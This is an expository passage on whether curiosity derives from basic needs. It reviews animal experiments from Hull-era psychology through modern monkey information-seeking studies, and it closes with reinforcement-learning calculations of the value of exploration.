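# Can curiosity be explained by basic maintenance motives?

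## What it means to derive curiosity from basic needs

Curiosity is a motive to find things out without expecting the information to serve another goal. Its origin is harder to explain than that of hunger, thirst or the need for air, because an animal without those would soon die. Exploring uses energy and can lead an animal into danger, yet many animals that are fed, watered and safe still explore. This behaviour may grow out of the basic needs, or curiosity may have a source of its own. The question applies to any agent, meaning anything that chooses between actions, whether an animal, a person, a robot or a computer program.

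In one experiment, mice with free food and water spent nearly as much time in a maze as thirsty mice did. Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, connected a mouse's home cage by a short tunnel to a dark maze with 63 junctions and 64 dead ends, and recorded the animal for seven hours without interfering. Ten mice had gone without water for up to a day and could get it only at one of the dead ends. Ten others had free food and water at home, and the maze contained neither. The researchers excluded one of these from the analysis because it barely entered the maze. The other nine spent 44 per cent of their time in the maze, compared with 47 per cent for the thirsty mice.

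The rate of re-entry was highest immediately after a mouse came home from the maze, and it fell to about a quarter of that over the next minute. If exploring satisfied an appetite the way a meal satisfies hunger, a mouse that had just returned should be the least inclined to go back. Rosenberg and colleagues take this pattern as evidence against a drive to explore that exploring itself satiates. But the pattern covers only minutes, during a single night in a new place, and interest might still wear off over weeks.

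### Motives with and without a set point

A maintenance motive drives an agent to keep some condition of itself within the range it needs to go on existing. The usual model is homeostasis, the body's automatic regulation of internal variables such as its temperature and the water, salt, sugar and oxygen in its blood. The body works to keep each variable at a value called its set point. Thirst grows as the body's water falls below its set point and subsides once drinking has restored it.

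Nobody has found an obvious set point for knowledge. In *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, Yu, Chang and Kanai (2019) distinguish homeostatic motivation, which returns a system to equilibrium and can be satiated, from heterostatic motivation, which pushes the system out of equilibrium. They classify curiosity as heterostatic. Such curiosity would continue after the agent had reached a fixed goal or met its present needs.

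The best-known attempt to fit such motives into one scheme is the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs. *A Theory of Human Motivation* (Maslow, 1943) puts physiological needs first, followed by safety, love, esteem and finally self-actualization, which is the desire to become everything one is capable of becoming. Maslow argued that an urgent unmet need crowds out the others. Once a person has largely met it, it stops motivating them ("a want that is satisfied is no longer a want") and the next need gradually emerges.

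The desire to know does not fit easily into this order of needs, as Maslow acknowledged. He allowed that knowledge helps to make people safe, and he thought that treating perception, intellect and learning as tools for satisfying the basic needs partly solved the problem of curiosity. But people often pursue facts at great risk to their safety, and having learned one thing, they want more detail or a wider view. He therefore postulated, "rather tentatively", a basic desire to know, with a desire to understand behind it. *On what motivates us* says that Clark Hull's drive theory, on which all behaviour serves to seek or avoid bodily states such as hunger and pain, could not accommodate either desire. Maslow's evidence was limited to clinical observations of intelligent people. His account of safety also complicates attempts to derive curiosity from maintenance motives, because the need for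 safety makes people prefer the familiar to the unfamiliar, so a motive to stay alive can suppress exploration as easily as prompt it.

### Three things called curiosity

Some of the disagreement is about what "curiosity" means. In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Nate Soares (2023) distinguishes three things that people conflate: behaviours that are useful for figuring out the world, an evolved drive that produces those behaviours in humans, and something people care about for its own sake, as part of what makes life fun.

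A driver hears an unfamiliar rattle in her car, so she slows down, speeds up, and listens at each speed. This is investigating behaviour, and a sufficiently careful machine could do the same. She may also feel drawn to the noise before she has considered whether it matters, and this is the drive. And she might well refuse a comfortable life with nothing left to find out, because she values finding things out. Soares, writing about predictions of what advanced AI would want, argues that the usefulness of investigating doesn't guarantee that an agent will value finding things out.

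Here, "exploration" means the behaviour, whatever its motive, and "curiosity" means a motive to seek information that does not depend on a further use for it. Exploration is instrumental when the agent undertakes it because it expects the information to serve another goal. Bodily needs can clearly produce some instrumental exploration. A hungry animal has to look for food, and it learns about its surroundings as it looks. In *Natural curiosity*, the philosopher Jennifer Nagel (2023) argues that an agent with no curiosity at all can pick up knowledge incidentally while it pursues other objectives, and that in some environments it will perform as well as any agent could. It is harder to explain in this way why an animal looks around when it needs nothing.

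### Four explanations and their reverse

Maintenance motives could account for curiosity in at least four ways.

Curiosity might be calculated from future needs. A traveller who arrives in a strange town after dinner walks round the streets near her hotel so that she will know where to find breakfast. She isn't hungry, but she expects to be. An agent with only bodily needs and some foresight would explore in the same way, and all of its exploration would be instrumental. A commenter on Soares's essay adds that an ideal agent of this kind may look curious to a naive observer although it "places zero intrinsic value on information", and that it would decline to investigate in cases where the observer expected it to.

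Curiosity might instead be learned. A dog that has several times found scraps in park bins will put its nose into every bin it passes, even straight after a meal. This takes no foresight, because food has followed exploring so often that exploring has become attractive in itself, as money does for people who at first wanted only what it buys. But Nagel reports an old observation by the psychologist Daniel Berlyne that play and exploration appear too early in life for young animals to have learned to associate them with other needs. If Berlyne was right, this kind of learning may still strengthen or redirect a tendency to explore, but it can't be the origin of that tendency.

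A third possibility is that natural selection produced curiosity as a separate motive because it helped animals survive. A toddler who has just eaten opens every cupboard in the kitchen, without a plan and without ever having found food there. Ancestors who behaved like this presumably grew up knowing more about their surroundings and left more descendants. The survey *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* says that curiosity brings no immediate selective advantage but lets an animal acquire skills that do. The same commenter on Soares's essay lists the conditions required for curiosity to be worthwhile. The surroundings must be too unpredictable for inherited behaviour to cope with, but not so unpredictable that knowledge goes out of date at once. The animal must be able to act on what it learns, remember it, and live long enough for the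 knowledge to make up for the effort of getting it.

On this account, survival explains why the toddler has the motive but does not describe what moves the toddler. Whether that counts as deriving curiosity from basic needs depends on whether one wants to explain the motive's origin or what moves the toddler. Another reader of the essay similarly remarked that the evolutionary history of the fear of death may be true, but that knowing it does not change how he makes decisions.

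Lastly, the two motives might be the same, because both follow from one quantity. For example, a householder keeps the heating at a steady temperature, apparently for comfort, and goes down to the cellar when he hears a strange noise at night, apparently out of curiosity. Perhaps he is avoiding surprise in both cases. The leading theory of this kind is the free energy principle, a proposal from neuroscience that, roughly, agents act to minimise the surprise in their observations. It is attractive because it would explain both motives with a single principle. Its defenders have to show that minimising surprise produces both kinds of behaviour without anyone building in a preference for information.

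Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026), in *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, reverse this derivation by proposing that moving and exploring are the objective and that bodily needs serve them, much as a hiker fills her water bottle to walk further. They treat thirst as a temporary drive that leads to a goal, such as choosing one of two nearby wells, and disappears once the animal has drunk, while the motive to explore persists throughout. Part of their argument is that if behaviour consists of many competing goals, something has to settle which of them is active, and if that is another goal, the same problem arises one level up. A single permanent objective would stop this regress. This seems a fair argument for having one objective at the top, but not for that objective being exploration. Moreno-Bote and colleagues themselves mention survival as another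 candidate.

These accounts are compatible. A dog could inherit some curiosity, learn that bins are worth investigating, and be capable of a little planning.

### Some terms from reinforcement learning

Much of the recent work on the question uses artificial agents, because a designer can choose exactly which motives to include. The main method is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward, a number it is trained to accumulate. The designer can base reward on the agent's simulated body (such as an increase in its stored energy), its environment (such as a point scored in a game), or anything else. The agent's policy gives the probability that it will take each available action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

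Rewards that come later usually count for less. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward, so that the agent maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on.

An invented example shows how the need for water can make exploring worthwhile. An animal knows of a spring that gives 5 units of water. A valley it has never visited has a spring that gives either 10 units or none, with equal probability. If the animal must choose without looking, it can expect an average of 5 units from either place. If it can look first, it will drink 10 units half the time and return to the known spring for 5 the other half, for an average of 7.5. The difference of 2.5 units is the value of information, which is how much better an agent expects to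 do if it learns something before it chooses.

Now suppose the drink is ten steps away. With a discount factor of 0.9, the 2.5 units are worth about 0.87 today, and the animal should look if the effort of looking is less than that. With a discount factor of 0.5, they are worth about 0.002, so almost any effort would be too much. Two agents with the same thirst and knowledge can therefore explore very different amounts. If the familiar spring already gave 10 units, looking would be worth nothing to either agent, however little they knew about the valley.

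Designers can also give the agent a curiosity bonus, which is an extra reward for novelty, surprise or learning itself. An agent with a large enough bonus would visit the valley even when no discovery there could change where it drinks. Such exploration shows that the bonus works, but not that curiosity can arise from needs.

The literature often describes such differences as "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", but authors use these words in opposite ways. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, complained that robotics researchers had defined intrinsic motivation only ad hoc. In one common usage, hunger is extrinsic. *Learning autonomy in two or three steps* quotes the researcher Gianluca Baldassarre, for whom extrinsic motivations depend on homeostatic needs detected in the body, and intrinsic ones on levels of skill and knowledge detected in the brain. Yu and colleagues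 instead count homeostatic motivation as one of two classes of intrinsic motivation, and some authors go further and call any reward intrinsic if the agent computes it internally. For Moreno-Bote and colleagues, a reward is intrinsic only if it depends on the agent's own policy, so the taste of sugar is extrinsic even though the signal arises inside the animal. It is safer to state where a reward comes from than to rely on either word.

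### Three tests

The explanations lead one to expect different behaviour, and three questions help to tell them apart in animals and machines alike.

One test is whether exploration continues when needs are met. The mice in the labyrinth pass this test, and so do octopuses in an experiment that Nagel describes. The octopuses were more likely to handle food when hungry, but they handled plastic toys equally often whether hungry or sated. A positive result rules out the simplest view, that exploring is a search for food triggered by present hunger. It rules out little else, because the traveller looking for tomorrow's breakfast and the dog at the bins would also pass.

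A harder test for the calculating agent is whether it will give up food or water for useless information. It should never do so, because the information cannot alter its choices. An agent with a separate motive to know should do so up to some limit, and monkeys will forgo juice to learn the result of a gamble early. But the experimenter is the one who judges the information useless. An animal from a world in which knowledge is nearly always useful may go on giving up food or water for it out of habit, or because it has not grasped that this case is different.

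One test is whether an agent stops exploring when nothing useful is left to learn. A calculating agent should stop as soon as further information could not improve its decisions, even if most of the maze is still unknown. An agent that has merely learned to associate exploring with food should slow down gradually as the food fails to appear. A curious agent should continue for as long as there is something to learn. Nagel discusses an example from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, a television screen showing random white noise, which supplies new information at every moment but no pattern that anybody could learn. A curious agent would get bored with it too, so a fair test has to offer something that the agent can learn but has no use for.

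## Rats and monkeys that explore when they are not hungry

If animals learn to be curious because exploring has brought them food, an animal that has never found food that way should have little reason to explore. Psychologists tested this and related ideas between about 1930 and 1960, mostly as evidence for or against Clark Hull's theory. According to *Competence Motivation*, Hull's account dominated the psychology of motivation in the late 1930s and the 1940s. Exploration had only a small part in it. Berlyne (1966), in *Curiosity and Exploration*, recalled that only a few isolated studies of such behaviour had appeared before about 1950.

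### Hull's theory of drives

Hull traced all behaviour to bodily deficits. An animal that has gone without food is in a state of drive, an internal push to act, which lasts until it eats. Thirst, pain and sexual arousal are also drives, and Young and Brown's *Drives* adds air hunger and the urges to sleep, urinate and keep a constant temperature. If a drive falls just after an animal does something, the animal becomes more likely to do it again in the same situation. Hull called this reinforcement. When a hungry rat presses a lever and gets a food pellet, its hunger falls, and it presses the lever sooner next time. Homeostatic reinforcement learning later gave the idea a mathematical form.

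Drives also supply the energy for habits that the animal already has. Hull wrote the tendency to act as a product,

E = D × H

where H is the strength of the habit, D is the total drive from all sources, and E is the resulting tendency. Hebb (1955), in *Drives and the C.N.S. (Conceptual Nervous System)*, likened drive in such theories to a car's engine and habit to its steering. Because E is a product, even the strongest habit produces no action when drive is zero. New habits form only when a drive falls, so an animal with no drive can't learn either. Taken strictly, the theory predicts that an animal with every need met will lie still.

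Animals and people do many things that don't get them food, and Hull's followers explained this by learning. One mechanism was secondary reinforcement, in which something that regularly accompanies food, such as the sight of the box that contains it, becomes rewarding in itself. The other was the secondary drive, in which a place or signal that has accompanied a need comes to arouse a drive by itself. Neal Miller had demonstrated a secondary drive with fear. He shocked rats in the white half of a two-compartment box until they ran into the black half. Later, with the shock switched off, the rats learned to turn a small wheel that opened the door between the two halves. The white half had come to frighten them, and leaving it reduced the fear.

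In *The Motivation of Behavior* (1961), a sympathetic account of Hull's theory, Judson Brown used the same mechanism to explain why people work for money. In his account, signs that money is short arouse a learned anxiety, and earning money relieves it.

Curiosity in a fed rat might arise because exploring has often led to food, or because the rat has been hungry in unfamiliar places before and such places now make it hungry again. Experimenters could test both explanations.

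### A grid, a puzzle and a window

In 1930 Henry Nissen put an electrified grid between rats and a maze, and the rats crossed it despite the shocks. *On what motivates us* cites this as one of the results that Hull's theory could not explain, but it also describes the rats as hungry, and a hungry rat has a reason to look for food in a place it hasn't searched. The experiment shows that rats will accept pain to explore, but it doesn't show why.

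If hunger caused rats to explore, hungrier rats should explore more, but experiments conflict on whether they do. K. C. Montgomery reported in 1953 that fed rats explored a small Y-shaped maze about a third more than hungry ones, while other experimenters found that hungry rats explored more. Montgomery proposed that exploring is a drive in its own right, which things outside the animal arouse and hunger weakens.

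In 1950, Harry Harlow and his colleagues in Wisconsin gave four rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle for twelve days and offered them nothing for solving it. Brown reports that monkeys in such experiments take a puzzle apart repeatedly and get better at it with practice, without food or any other conventional reward.

Harlow also tested the effect of rewards. Di Domenico and Ryan (2017), in *The Emerging Neuroscience of Intrinsic Motivation*, report that monkeys rewarded for working on the puzzles later played with them less of their own accord than monkeys that had received nothing. This counts against the idea that a hidden association with food made the puzzles attractive, because adding real food should have made them more so. The evidence isn't decisive, since the rewarded monkeys may have been put off when an expected raisin didn't arrive, and psychologists still argue about how rewards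 affect interest in people.

Robert Butler, who worked with Harlow, rewarded monkeys with nothing but a view. He shut a monkey in a dimly lit box with opaque walls and two small doors, one yellow and one blue. The blue door was always unlocked, and a monkey that pushed it could look out at the laboratory for about 30 seconds. The monkeys learned to push the blue door and ignore the yellow one, and most kept pushing steadily for many hours. Butler later found that they pushed more often the longer they had gone without seeing anything. The view provided no food and, unlike Nissen's maze, gave the monkeys nowhere to search for it.

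### Looking for a learned hunger

None of these experiments tested where the motive came from. A monkey might enjoy looking out of a window because, in its earlier life, looking around had often come before eating. In 1954, Arlo Myers and Neal Miller tried to observe such learning as it happened, using the same black and white box in which Miller had taught rats to fear white walls.

This experiment used hunger instead of shock. Myers and Miller put hungry rats in the white compartment, where touching the door let them into the black one to eat. Three groups had 10, 30 or 70 of these trials, and a control group had none. The experimenters then fed all the rats until they would eat no more and put them back in the white compartment, where pressing a small lever now opened the door to the black one, which held no food.

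All four groups learned to press the lever about equally well. If hunger behaved as fear does, the white walls would have made the trained rats hungry again, and getting away from the walls would have relieved that hunger. The rats with 70 trials should then have learned best, and the controls hardly at all. After further experiments, Myers and Miller rejected the idea of a learned hunger and concluded that the rats were perhaps pressing the lever because they tend to explore unfamiliar places.

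Brown offered several explanations for the failure. Hunger may change too slowly to become attached to a signal the way a sudden fright does. The trained rats had been hungry on both sides of the door, so black walls may have aroused as much hunger as white ones. And if learned hunger consists partly of stomach contractions, a full stomach may prevent it. Any of these could explain why training made no difference, but not why the controls, which had never been fed in the apparatus, learned to press the lever. Something about getting to the other compartment rewarded them even though they had just eaten their fill.

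Other attempts to produce a learned hunger did no better. In an earlier experiment, Anderson trained hungry rats in one maze, then fed them and found that they did well in a second maze while no longer hungry, as if the maze now supplied the drive. But he had only five rats in each group, and Siegel could not confirm the result when he repeated the essential part with a different maze in 1943. Calvin, Bicknell and Sperling put rats in a striped triangular box for half an hour a day over 24 days. One group had gone 22 hours without food before each session, and the other only one hour. When both groups were later equally hungry, the first ate more in the box. But the second group may have learned to doze there, and Siegel and MacDonnel did not find the difference when they carefully repeated the experiment. Brown, who did not want to discredit Hull's theory, concluded that there was no convincing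 evidence that hunger can be learned as fear can.

That rules out curiosity as a learned form of hunger, but exploring could still have become appealing through secondary reinforcement. The difficulty is that learned responses fade once their reward stops, a process called extinction. A rat that has learned to run down an alley for food gives up after enough trips to an empty dish. If looking around were a habit of this kind, Butler's monkeys should have tired of their window within a session or two, since no meal ever followed. Brown himself noted that interest in a new object weakens when the experimenter leaves the object in place, unlike a food habit, which weakens when the food is taken away. The rat loses interest because it has become familiar with the object, and it recovers some of that interest after a rest.

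A follower of Hull can always look for a food connection that the experimenter missed. Brown pointed out that laboratory chow pellets are often rectangular and roughly wood-coloured, so a rat that sniffs at a wooden block in a maze may be treating it as possible food. He also noted that it is hard to feed a rat until no hunger remains. These are sensible cautions about particular rat experiments, but they don't apply to a monkey looking out of a window, and they conflict with Berlyne's observation about how early in life exploration appears.

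### Fear, boredom and confinement

A better defense of Hull's theory than appealing to food is that exploring reduces some other drive. The theory requires only that some drive falls when an animal explores, and it need not be hunger. Butler's monkeys sat alone in a dim box. If confinement made them anxious, seeing other monkeys or a familiar room would have calmed them, and this relief would have reinforced the pushing.

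Brown supported this by arguing against Harlow and Butler, who had said that outside stimuli arouse a drive to explore. The monkey cannot see the laboratory until it has opened the door, so the view cannot be what moves it to open the door, and it must already have some motive before then. He suggested anxiety, the noises of the colony, having nothing to see, or expecting to see something. He also pointed out that monkeys would not learn to open the door to see a large dog or to hear recordings of other monkeys in distress. But this finding is consistent with either explanation, because a curious monkey may still prefer not to look at a dog.

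Fear usually works against exploration. Rats resist leaving the home cage to explore a raised runway, and young chimpanzees will not approach a strange object until it has been near them for a long time. In some experiments exploration rises over repeated sessions and then declines, which fits the idea that the animal first loses its fear and then its interest. Di Domenico and Ryan accept that new things often cause anxiety, and that animals investigate partly to find out whether to approach or retreat. But they argue that this cannot fully explain exploration, because animals also seek out novelty and act on their surroundings to produce it. An animal that wanted only to be less anxious could stay where everything was familiar. The mice in the labyrinth were free to do that, but they kept going out again.

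It is harder to rule out that the rats simply wanted to escape a cramped box. In many of the rat experiments, the new place was also bigger, and Brown cites evidence that the chance to run is itself rewarding to a rat. Chapman and Levy controlled for the extra space in 1957 and found that novelty could still reinforce behavior, but the effect disappeared when they made the rats hungry.

Boredom is the most interesting candidate. Myers and Miller suggested that monotony and enforced inactivity produce a drive, and that variety and freedom to act reduce it. *Stimulation Drives* describes a similar proposal, a general drive for sensory stimuli that grows the longer an animal goes without them. Butler's finding about monkeys deprived of a view supports it, and so does an experiment on people. Hebb reports that his colleagues at McGill University paid male students $20 a day to lie still and see,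 hear and touch almost nothing. The students got food whenever they asked. They were content for four to eight hours, then became steadily more miserable. When they were offered a recorded talk for six-year-olds on the dangers of alcohol, some asked to hear it 15 or 20 times in 30 hours. One student who badly needed money left to do hard labour for $7 or $8 a day.

Seiler and Dan (2024), in *Boredom and curiosity*, compare boredom to hunger and curiosity to appetite. Boredom pushes an animal away from surroundings that offer too little information, and curiosity draws it towards a particular source, just as someone who isn't hungry may still want a cake they see in a shop window. They think boredom protects mental health from the effects of sensory deprivation, as hunger protects the body from starvation. They also warn that researchers can seldom tell boredom from curiosity by behaviour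 alone. A patient leafing through a magazine in a waiting room might be bored by the room or curious about a headline, so Seiler and Dan recommend checking behavioural tests against people's reports of their own state.

If the boredom theory is right, Hull's principle that drive reduction reinforces behaviour would still hold, but exploration could not be derived from bodily needs such as food, water and air. The monkey would open the door because it needs stimulation, a need that was added to the list because animals explore. Brown recognised that if the monkey has a drive to see, and seeing reduces it, the theory is still a drive-reduction theory but not a need-reduction theory.

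The misery of the McGill students makes it somewhat plausible that animals need stimulation to survive, but those students were deprived of almost all sensation. The mice had an ordinary cage to go back to, so their quick returns to the maze do not look like attempts to make up for a lack of stimulation.

### Berlyne's and White's alternatives

Several psychologists in the 1950s stopped looking for a more basic drive behind curiosity. In *Theoretical Background*, Zuckerman describes their view that curiosity is itself a primary drive, arising from novel stimuli or tensions in the brain rather than from recurring tissue deficits.

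Berlyne developed this view most carefully, keeping much of Hull's theory. As Brown describes Berlyne's account, a new stimulus provokes an unlearned response that produces a drive, perceptual curiosity. Exploring the stimulus reduces the drive, which reinforces whatever the animal did to reach it, and the stimulus stops arousing the drive as it becomes familiar. Berlyne later distinguished this from epistemic curiosity, the desire for knowledge, which he thought was mainly human. The theory explains why rats in a T-shaped maze tend to take the arm they did not take last time. It also fits Montgomery's finding that rats would repeat the same turn if he changed the stimuli between trials, because they were avoiding the same sights rather than the same movement.

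Brown complained that this kind of explanation easily becomes circular. If a rat approaches a strange object, the experimenter credits it with a curiosity drive, and if it backs away, with a fear drive. Nobody had a measure of novelty that was independent of whether animals explored, or had said in advance which behaviour required the new drive. This was a fair objection to much of the literature, and it is a reason not to treat the word "curiosity" as an explanation. But it doesn't support deriving exploration from hunger, and the predictions of that theory turned out to be wrong.

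A deeper problem for Berlyne is that animals seek out the very things that arouse the drive, whereas people rarely make themselves hungry to enjoy the relief of eating. Hebb had come to identify drive with arousal, the general alertness that the brain stem maintains. He suggested that animals prefer a moderate level of arousal, so they seek excitement when arousal is low and avoid it when arousal is high. On this view, the same animal may open one door and refuse another. This preferred level would be a set point, making curiosity homeostatic after all, but the animal would be regulating something with no direct connection to food or water.

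Robert White drew the more radical conclusion in a 1959 review of the evidence. He argued that exploring is unlike eating or drinking because no final act ends it, and because animals often behave so as to increase their supposed exploratory drive. He proposed that they have a motive to deal effectively with their surroundings, which he called effectance. Di Domenico and Ryan quote his description of it as "what the neuromuscular system wants to do when it is otherwise unoccupied". On this view, animals need no drive to start exploring, and hunger interrupts them. Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019) find the same idea in Robert Woodworth, who wrote in 1918 that animals come equipped to be active and to explore.

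White's proposal fits Harlow's puzzle experiments better than Berlyne's does. A monkey that has taken the same hasp and pin apart a hundred times must have little left to discover about them, so a drive aroused by novelty should have faded. The monkey may simply like making things happen. If so, the puzzle experiments, often cited as proof of curiosity, are only partly evidence of a wish to find things out. Rats exploring a new place are better evidence of that wish, because their interest does fade as the place becomes familiar.

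White's effectance theory predicts less than Berlyne's theory because an animal might do almost anything to have an effect. White could explain why a fed monkey is active, but less easily why it prefers looking out the window to rattling the door.

### Paying for useless information

Later experimenters found a way to separate the desire for information from bodily needs, which neither Hull nor his critics could do cleanly. They offered animals advance news of a reward that the animals could not change. Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka reported the standard version in 2009. A thirsty monkey chose between two targets on a screen, and whichever it chose, it received a large or a small drink of water a few seconds later, with equal probability. One target was followed by a symbol that showed which drink was coming, and the other by a symbol that gave no information. The monkeys came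 to strongly prefer the informative target, although both targets gave them the same amount of water on average.

That preference did not reduce the amount of water they received. In 2015, Tommy Blanchard, Benjamin Hayden and Bromberg-Martin let monkeys choose between gambles that differed both in the amount of water at stake and in whether the animal would learn the result early. The monkeys gave up some water to find out sooner. An agent that understood the task and wanted only water would not have done so.

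The simplest version of secondary reinforcement cannot explain a preference for the informative symbols, even though the symbol for a large drink has regularly accompanied water. If a large drink is worth 1 and a small one 0, the good-news symbol is worth 1 and the bad-news symbol 0, which averages 0.5. The symbol that reveals nothing is always worth 0.5. A learner that values each symbol by the water it predicts should therefore be indifferent between seeing the informative symbols and seeing the uninformative one.

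An animal that wants only food or water would still care about advance news of a reward if good news attracted it more than bad news put it off, and there are signs that this happens. Jessica Stagner and Thomas Zentall reported in 2010 that pigeons preferred an option that gave food 20 per cent of the time, with a coloured light announcing the result, to one that gave food 50 per cent of the time with uninformative lights. The pigeons gave up more than half the food they could have had, and a taste for knowledge seems unlikely to explain so large a sacrifice. They may just be strongly drawn to a light that always means food, in which case their behaviour still depends on food. The same explanation, in a milder form, could apply to the monkeys. Their sacrifice for news about water is therefore weaker evidence of curiosity than it first appears, since the news concerns a bodily need.

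Information that has nothing to do with food or drink makes a fairer test. People will pay to learn the answer to an intriguing question, and Seiler and Dan list this willingness among the standard measures of curiosity. In 2020, Johnny King Lau and colleagues ran a human counterpart to Nissen's grid experiment. They showed people magic tricks, trivia questions and pictures of food, and then offered them a gamble. Those who won would learn how the trick was done, learn the answer or get the food, and those who lost faced an electric shock. The more curious people were about a trick or a question, the more readily they took the risk. They probably did not do so because the explanation of a trick might be useful in conversation.

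Animals also work for food when the same food is free. Glen Jensen found in 1963 that rats trained to press a lever for pellets went on pressing while a full dish stood beside them. Hebb mentions unpublished work at McGill in which rats with a short, direct path to food very often took a longer, more variable one that involved a search. Hull's theory can't easily explain the extra effort, since the free food would have reduced the same hunger sooner. But planning might explain it, because a rat that keeps checking the alternatives will know where to go if the dish is empty tomorrow. Rats also put in less of this extra effort when they are very hungry, as one would expect if it were a precaution. These results are therefore stronger evidence against Hull's theory than for curiosity.

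### What the brain evidence can show

Lau and colleagues also scanned their participants' brains. When people accepted a gamble for either food or an answer, activity rose in the striatum, a region deep in the brain closely involved in reward and action. One possible interpretation is that curiosity is a kind of hunger.

The inference doesn't follow, because a person who can weigh either an answer or a sandwich against a shock must somewhere compare very different goods on a common scale, and that stage will be active whatever the origin of each desire. Each point in a brain scan also averages the activity of a vast number of neurons, so two separate populations can look like one. Blanchard and colleagues recorded from single cells in the monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, which helps to evaluate options, and found that these cells did not use a single code for the value of information and the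 amount of water.

Hunger and curiosity could also share machinery because hunger came to draw on exploration, rather than the reverse. Di Domenico and Ryan discuss Jaak Panksepp, who argued that mammals have a general "SEEKING" system, built around neurons that release dopamine. It drives the search for food when the body is short of energy, but it also runs the rest of the time and keeps the animal investigating. Rats will work for electrical stimulation of this system, and while receiving it they run about and sniff at everything instead of settling down as a fed animal would. If Panksepp is right, hunger uses a tendency to explore that does not depend on hunger.

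Some findings suggest that the circuits are at least partly separate. *On what motivates us* describes patients with damage to the basal ganglia (which include the striatum) who rarely start anything on their own but perform complex tasks normally when prompted. It also cites an experiment in which stimulating certain amygdala cells with light altered behaviour aimed at outside rewards but not spontaneously motivated behaviour. These results are no better as evidence of origins, because one motive could have grown out of another and still run on a different circuit in the adult. Two otherwise unrelated motives could also share a circuit.

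### What learning from meals leaves unexplained

Only an animal's history can show where its curiosity came from, and that evidence counts strongly against curiosity being learned from feeding. Rats that had never eaten in Myers and Miller's box learned to open its door when they were not hungry. Monkeys worked for hours for a view that no meal followed, and young animals explore before they have had time to connect exploring with food. Learning can still direct curiosity, as when a dog investigates bins because it has found scraps in them, and it may make some animals more inquisitive than others, but only if they already have a tendency to explore.

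Judged by the three tests, these animals keep exploring after they have eaten and drunk. They will also make sacrifices for information they cannot use, though in the clearest examples of animals giving up food or water, the information is about food or water. They stop exploring when things become familiar, whereas a calculating agent would stop once it had nothing useful left to learn. We would expect roughly this behavior from a separate motive, but a crude inherited rule such as "look at new things" would also produce it.

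The experiments don't show where such a rule came from. A rat that explores without ever having learned that exploring brings food may have inherited the tendency from ancestors that ate better because they explored. Selection for better feeding would then have produced the tendency over many generations, and an experiment on a single animal could not detect that.

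## Agents trained only for reward that learn to explore

Designers of an artificial agent can leave out curiosity and see whether the agent still explores, which experimenters can't do with a rat. A short calculation suggests that it should, as long as it has enough time left to use what it finds.

### A spring and a well

An animal knows a spring that has water on 60 per cent of days. It has also noticed a new well, which is equally likely to have water on 90 per cent of days or on 10 per cent. One visit shows which is true. The animal can go to only one place a day, and all it wants is to drink.

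If only today matters, it should go to the spring, where its chance of a drink is 0.6. At the well the chance is 0.5. Over ten days the spring gives 6 drinks on average. An animal that tries the well first can expect half a drink on the first day. From then on it uses the well if the well is good and the spring if it isn't, which averages 0.75 drinks a day. That makes

0.5 + 9 × 0.75 = 7.25

drinks, so the visit gains 1.25. Two days are already enough to justify it, though only just (1.25 drinks against 1.2).

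The difference is far larger if one dry day kills. An animal that relies on the spring survives ten days with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. If it tries the well first, its chance is

½ × 0.9¹⁰ + ½ × 0.1 × 0.6⁹ ≈ 0.175

or about 17.5 per cent, nearly all of it from the case in which the well is good. Going to the well makes it more likely to die on the first day, but staying with the spring is almost certain to kill it within ten. Maslow thought that the need for safety makes people prefer the familiar. Here the familiar place is the dangerous one, and a motive to stay alive recommends the unknown.

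If the spring never fails, exploring gains the animal nothing, and it may miss a drink while it is away. Most land animals are in this position with air. They need it more urgently than water, but they have no reason to look for a second supply. A seal hunting under sea ice does have a reason, because its breathing hole can freeze over.

Exploring is worthwhile even while the present supply is perfect, if that supply could fail. Suppose the spring has water every day but has a one in five chance of drying up this season, and the only known substitute is a muddy pool that has water on 60 per cent of days. On the day the spring fails, an animal that has already looked at the well has a 75 per cent chance of a drink instead of 60. Allowing for the one in five chance of failure, looking in advance therefore raises its chance of surviving that day by a fifth of 15 percentage points, or 3 points.

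Knowledge also goes out of date. In the example of the spring that has water on 60 per cent of days, suppose that a bad well has a 2 per cent chance each day of turning good. An animal that plans ten days ahead should check the well again after eight days, when the chance that it has recovered passes one in seven. So a calculating animal, which would eventually finish exploring a fixed world, has to keep rechecking a changing one. This is as close as calculation comes to an open-ended drive to explore, but the animal still makes each visit only because it might find water.

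### The value of information

The same sum gives the value of information for any decision:

value = average over possible findings of (best expected payoff given the finding) − best expected payoff now

Knowing about the well adds 0.75 − 0.6 = 0.15 drinks a day on average. The first visit means 0.1 fewer drinks on average, because the well is the worse option that day. Over ten days, the animal loses 0.1 drinks once and gains 0.15 nine times, so the net gain is again 1.25 drinks.

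The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent can't expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before it chooses, because it can still do whatever it would have done without looking. It can expect to do better if some possible finding would change its choice. The proof assumes that the agent updates its beliefs correctly and that looking changes nothing else. The second assumption fails, for example, when a card player is caught peeking.

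When no finding would change the agent's choice, the theorem guarantees only that looking does no harm. The agent is then indifferent, and won't look if looking takes even slight effort. A curious agent would make that effort, so the theorem doesn't prove that every rational agent is curious.

When there are many options, each visit to one of them delays visits to the others, and the sum gets harder. The standard model is the multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines, in which each arm pays out with its own unknown probability. In the 1970s John Gittins found an exact solution for an agent that discounts later rewards. The agent can give each arm a single number and always pull the arm with the highest. The number, now called the Gittins index, is the guaranteed payment per pull that would make the agent indifferent between taking that payment for ever and trying the arm with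 the option of falling back on the payment. For the well, with a discount factor γ, it is

index = (0.5 − 0.05γ) / (1 − 0.5γ)

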